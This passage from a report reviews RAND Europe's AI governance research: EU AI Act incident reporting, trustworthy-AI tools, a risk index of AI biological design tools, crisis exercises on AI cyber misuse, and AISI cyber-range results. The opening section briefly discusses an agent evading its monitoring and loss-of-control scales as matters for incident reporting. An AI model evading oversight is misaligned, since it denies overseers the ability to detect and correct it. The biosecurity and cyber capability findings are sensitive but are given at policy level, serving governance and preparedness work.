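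These are sensible first steps, but the word "adequately" in the definition doesn't settle whether one agent that evades its monitoring for an hour is an emergency. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, although policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale. Isolated incidents in deployed systems count as level 2, while at level 5 control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to escalate, provided that companies report what they see.

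China has taken a more administrative approach. Its authorities group AI security incidents with natural disasters, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### EU and American rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act already makes some incident reporting compulsory. RAND explained the law to American legislators' staff in a series of short papers based on a rapid literature review, described in *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024). Salil Gunashekar of RAND Europe worked on the series with colleagues from US RAND and the University of Michigan.

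Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, explain that the EU AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of these models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from any of these duties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

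Whether a model falls into the stricter tier depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations. The EU set the threshold at 10²⁵ and President Biden's 2023 executive order at 10²⁶, so the EU rules covered more models. The EU also requires certain tests, whereas the executive order required developers only to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. Smith and colleagues suggested, as options rather than firm recommendations, that the United States could work with the EU on testing standards, require companies to give American authorities whatever they report to the EU, and track how companies manage risks and incidents.

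The second paper in the series covered privacy. Its policy options included limiting the data companies may collect and requiring audits, according to insideAI News' *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024).

The American part of the comparison is now out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the federal government has since opposed state efforts to regulate the most advanced models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The states may matter more as a result. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects California, New York and Illinois to shape American policy, because many developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard.

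The European half has proved more accurate. Under the Act's timetable, the duties on providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Smith and colleagues expected large American companies to comply with EU rules to keep access to its market. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have since signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Negele and colleagues report.

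Much of the early-warning problem that concerns Somani and colleagues remains unsolved under the Act. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that evades oversight without causing such harm could fall outside the definition, even though the evasion might be the most useful warning.

### Tools for trustworthy AI

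Laws and principles set goals for AI developers but often don't specify how to meet them. The British Embassy in Washington therefore commissioned RAND Europe, through the FCDO and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to survey the practical tools available in the UK and the US. Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues spent eight weeks searching documents and databases, interviewing ten experts and collecting suggestions online for *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (2024).

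The researchers found 233 tools, 163 of them American, 66 British and four joint. About 72 per cent of the American tools were technical, such as software that tests a model for bias, compared with 56 per cent of the British ones. British organisations relied more on procedures. For example, they accounted for 13 of the 18 audit processes, although Britain had far fewer tools overall. Engineers use Microsoft's Counterfit, a technical tool, to attack their own models and find weaknesses. Developers and executives use Rolls-Royce's Aletheia framework to work through 32 questions about social impact, trust and governance.

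The totals are a poor measure of how well either country protects people, because Gunashekar and colleagues counted large toolkits and single tools alike, and some of the "tools" are high-level guidelines. More importantly, they found that developers and users rarely conduct formal assessments of whether the tools work. The researchers recommend building such assessments into development and use. Their other proposals are to track new tools, share lessons, agree on vocabulary, work with international bodies, and provide data and computing power to people who develop tools.

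The study was meant to support cooperation between two governments whose approaches have since diverged. The United States has renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain has renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Practical work has continued at DSIT, which has since studied the British market for AI assurance through an industry survey, interviews and focus groups. The OECD was still adding entries to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* in August 2026, including a toolkit that matches test evidence to American standards and the EU AI Act.

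### Cloud computing and dependence on the United States

In April 2025 the European Commission asked for evidence on a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which it expected to propose in late 2025 or early 2026 (*Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, 2025). In July 2025 Shamir and Negele submitted *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), which assessed the planned law's aims and recommended a strategy for AI computing based on trends in the technology. The Commission could still change the draft at that point, so the consultation gave RAND Europe a direct way to contribute to EU lawmaking. But many organisations respond to such consultations, so a matching provision in the final proposal would not prove that RAND Europe had caused it.

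The AGI study sets out a fuller case for computing capacity in Europe. Reliance on American cloud companies strengthens their dominance and exposes European users to shortages when demand is high. Distant data centres may also respond too slowly for robots or self-driving vehicles. Building enough capacity will be difficult, however. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but American capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027.

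The proposal came out by early June 2026, when the data centre industry association EUDCA (2026) welcomed it. It belongs to a wider package on technological sovereignty, which also covers semiconductors, as the law firm CMS explains in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*. The draft would speed up permits for data centres and set levels of assurance for cloud and AI services that public bodies buy. These levels bear on which uses of AI need full European control and which can rely on foreign suppliers, a question that Negele and colleagues wanted their preparedness report to settle. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* supports the faster permits but objects that Europe can't realistically achieve the independence from foreign law, ownership and supply chains that the highest levels would require. The European Parliament and national governments must approve the draft before it becomes law.

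Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, examines the same dependence from the American side. The study concerns US strategic interests, so it belongs with RAND's American work. Giambertoni compares four futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI earns most of the money and in how openly developers release advanced models. Cooperation on compatible testing and standards, and on a secure supply of chip-making machines, is worthwhile in all four. Giambertoni considers export controls on ASML necessary but warns that lost sales to China put pressure on research that American chipmakers also need. Giambertoni regards European unease about relying on the United States as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. The study supports Negele and colleagues' concern about dependence, but also suggests Europe might gain more by offering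 ASML's strength as a shared asset than by threatening to withhold it.

### International AI institutions

In these studies, RAND's researchers favour links between existing national bodies over a new global regulator. Smith and colleagues proposed that the EU AI Office and American standards officials work together on testing, and Somani and colleagues want AI safety institutes to coordinate across borders. But the existing network has gaps. Negele and colleagues note that Germany does not take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the AI Office has no security mandate, which could hamper it in the emergencies that Somani and colleagues describe. RAND Europe has since taken such problems to senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through crisis exercises, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises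 in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

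## Tool scoring, crisis exercises and surveys

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, individually scored specialised AI tools used in biology to help officials preparing for AI emergencies decide which ones to watch. They published the results in 2025 as the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

### The Global Risk Index

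AI-enabled biological tools are specialised systems trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict the effects of a mutation. They can speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but some could also help a person make a pathogen more dangerous. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), a presentation on the project, Zakaria argues that the safeguards used for chatbots suit these tools poorly. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a harmful request, but a biological tool works directly on genetic sequences and protein structures. Many tools also need only modest computing power and public data, so export controls on advanced chips do little to limit who builds them. Nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it openly.

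The researchers first defined eight categories. Four cover the design of proteins, small molecules, genomes and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). One covers predicting a pathogen's properties, and another covers predicting how it interacts with its host. The last two are immune system models for developing vaccines, and software that plans, simulates or automates experiments.

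They then looked for tools in all eight categories. A literature search found 890, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The researchers judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, and from those they chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, give the total as 1,107. The difference doesn't affect the ratings, which cover only the 57 chosen tools.

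The researchers rated each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the two ratings into one score. For example, a reliable, free-to-download tool for predicting how a virus might escape immunity would be a more urgent concern than an equally capable prototype that its developers share with a few colleagues.

| Rating | Suggested response | Tools | Share of the 57 |
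|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Take action | 13 | 23 per cent |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26 per cent |
| Remaining tools | No immediate action | 29 | 51 per cent |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several Red tools have capabilities such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, and Chan and colleagues report that the index's researchers found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and its accessibility. Developers apparently did not restrict riskier tools more than others, although a sample of 57 could miss a weak relationship.

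Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The tools on the full list came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24, so no single government could control them.

The index has most clearly influenced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. An update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), used the index's data to chart the growth of biological tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. That percentage describes a deliberately chosen shortlist and can't be applied to biological AI as a whole, because nobody rated the other tools.

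A Red rating also does not measure how likely an attack is, since an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skills and a good deal of luck. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review written before the index, found much of the existing research speculative and concluded that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Chan and colleagues, writing two years later, thought the barriers were falling but knew of no published case in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and shown in the laboratory that it worked.

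The index is best seen as a first sift to pick out tools for deeper assessment. Testing every tool in a laboratory would be a poor alternative. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that designing a new virus and measuring its virulence would probably be too dangerous and expensive. It recommends that governments regularly survey the literature for published evidence of dangerous capabilities.

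Scoring tools separately can also miss risks that come from combining them. *Toward relational biosecurity* describes "compositional risk", which arises when people connect models, data and workflows that each look acceptable alone. Zakaria likewise warns that biological tools may become easier to misuse when someone links them to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason. AI agents have improved a lot since the researchers scored the tools, so some tools that needed no action in 2025 may need it now.

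### Withheld names and the planned observatory

The published index doesn't name the 57 tools, so outsiders can't check whether a rating is fair or whether a second team would have reached the same one. The missing names also made it hard for Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) to compare the index with American and British rules in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They had to build a substitute list from 361 protein-engineering models in Epoch AI's database. They could trace only 103 of these to a country, and some influential protein models were missing.

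Even with their substitute, Manlangit and colleagues could identify a gap in the law. In 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents, they found no enforceable rule that applies when AI produces a protein design. Existing controls start later, for instance when a customer orders synthetic DNA.

The security case for withholding the names is strong. An attacker could use a public list of Red tools to choose which ones to try, and anyone could download most of them. Manlangit and colleagues assume the names were left out deliberately and withhold names themselves. Vetted scientists from outside the two organisations could still check the ratings independently by scoring a sample again, and RAND Europe could publish how often their scores matched the originals without naming any tools.

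RAND plans to replace the one-off index with the Risk Index Observatory, a platform that would track new tools continuously. Eventually, automated web searches would find tools soon after their release. A specialised language model would make a first assessment from their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important. Governments would receive early warnings about new high-risk capabilities.

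The public would see summaries and charts on a website, while trusted government users could see the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate.

Continuous updating would keep the index from going out of date, a serious problem in a field that changes this quickly. It would do less about secrecy, because officials could examine individual ratings but most independent scientists still couldn't. Automation would also introduce a new source of error. If the language model misread a paper and gave a dangerous tool a low priority, the experts might never look at that tool.

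### Language models and the Paris workshop

US RAND has studied a different biological risk, that general-purpose language models could help people plan an attack. In a 2024 experiment, researchers in its Global and Emerging Risks division compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in viability. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. This does not contradict the index's results, because the index grades specialised software and involves no attack planning.

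The experiment's result is also too old to reassure anyone about current models. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Results from controlled studies are more mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a trial with 153 participants in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. However, in a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on computers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Physical laboratory work still seems to be the harder barrier.

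RAND Europe held a workshop for specialists on both kinds of AI in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside that month's AI Action Summit. Its partners were US RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. About 25 experts from government, industry and research answered questionnaires beforehand, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and collaboration in three sessions.

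The participants wanted to replace broad scenarios with measurable indicators. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that they favoured "if-then" thresholds, which tie a warning sign to a response agreed in advance. For example, if a model passed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, its developer would have to restrict access before releasing it. These thresholds let officials act without first calculating the probability of an attack, but somebody still has to choose the test and the passing score.

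The workshop also produced eight proposals, according to RAND's summary of the same name. They included common safety standards, safe testing environments, and flexible coalitions of willing governments and organisations. These are the views of a small invited group, but they are useful for deciding what to study. The index, published later that year, was one attempt at the measurement participants had asked for.

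### Crisis exercises in three countries

RAND Europe's tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision makers in an invented crisis, moved from biology to cybersecurity in 2026. RAND Europe developed the 2026 exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The organisers held one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

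The crisis exercises used the "Day After" method, which RAND developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises and later applied to cyberattacks. Participants typically face an emergency set in the near future, then return to the present and discuss what their government should have prepared.

The crisis centred on FlowGPT, an invented frontier model that the participants' government had publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers had to decide whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine operational problem. They also had some power over the developer, but using it would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had treated as a strategic asset.

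They couldn't judge the model's dangers themselves because the government had no reliable way to test it, so they depended on what the developer chose to disclose. The developer had an obvious reason to play down the problem.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Its trained parameters were public, so anyone could copy, change and run it, and pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Ministers shifted their attention to protecting possible targets. Some proposed limiting access to the model, while others wanted to simulate attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses.

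The officials also disagreed about how widely to share intelligence about the attacks. Sharing it with only a few trusted allies would protect sensitive sources, but the same model threatened everyone, which was a reason to share it even with potential adversaries.

Shamir and colleagues report that participants had spent valuable time arguing about when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on this beforehand. They also wanted reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks, and public bodies with enough technical skill to evaluate models independently. Another proposal was that governments make public funding and contracts conditional on developers sharing more information. During a crisis, participants found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than silence or a general warning. They considered international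 cooperation necessary but found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

The exercises are good evidence about how officials reason under pressure. The same issues dominated all three sessions, so they are less likely to have come from one country's politics or one forceful participant. Still, three role-plays can't show how probable such a crisis is or whether the proposed measures would work. The organisers also built some of the lessons into the scenario. For example, they gave the ministers, who concluded that governments need an independent way to test FlowGPT, no such way to do so. AISI, which does this kind of testing, helped to design the exercises.

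Real models now have capabilities close to those in the scenario. In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network, without human help, in every run that they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

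AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off, no active defenders and some extra starting access caused by a setup error. Real criminals would usually face defenders and, with a commercial model, safeguards. The second turn of the exercise removes most of the safeguards' protection. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so governments may have a short time to prepare for a freely available model with similar abilities.

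The test also shows one way the scenario fits Britain less well. The ministers in the exercise had to trust the developer, whereas AISI could measure the danger itself. Germany has no such institute, so it is closer to the ministers' position.

### Monitoring AI in critical infrastructure

AISI has also hired RAND Europe to study what happens when the operators of essential services, such as energy and water, start using advanced AI themselves. The contract is worth £348,959, according to Contracts Finder (2026), the British government's procurement site. Bidding closed on 5 December 2025, and the government awarded the contract two weeks later. The work was due to run from 5 January to 6 July 2026.

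RAND Europe's task is to develop methods for identifying and monitoring the risks, so that departments and regulators can prepare for them. The notice doesn't prescribe how. The task is difficult partly because risk can build up across companies even when each one makes a sensible choice. If most electricity suppliers relied on the same AI model, one fault or successful attack could affect them all, and a regulator that inspected them separately might miss the shared dependence.

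RAND Europe found a similar problem in its research on supply chains. AI is spreading quickly through them, and hidden dependencies and unclear responsibilities make it hard to tell who should manage the risks. The researchers recommend that companies, insurers and regulators work together to keep supply chains resilient.

RAND says the infrastructure contract is meant to produce a practical framework for monitoring how AI adoption may affect resilience. In December 2026, five months after the contract's end date, RAND's project list still showed the work as under way and included no results.

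### AI in research, health care and work

RAND Europe's other current studies deal with ordinary uses of AI. It is running the UK's first National AI in Research survey and will analyse and report the results, which are not yet available. The survey could show which researchers use AI and for what, provided that non-users are as willing to respond as daily users. It would be weaker evidence on whether AI improves research, because people often misjudge how much a new tool helps them.

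RAND Europe is part of DECIDE, a rapid evaluation team led by the University of Oxford. DECIDE is studying how the National Health Service (NHS) uses AI to direct patients to the right service when they first seek care, especially in general practice, but has not yet published results from this evaluation. Speed alone would be a poor measure of success, since a system could shorten queues while sending a few seriously ill patients to the wrong service.

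A third study looks at how the business models of global technology companies affect working conditions in the EU. RAND Europe is doing the research because new technology and changing business practices have created problems for regulators and labour market institutions. RAND Europe has not yet reported findings. Its description of the project doesn't single out AI, so the study may not separate AI's effects from those of other technology.
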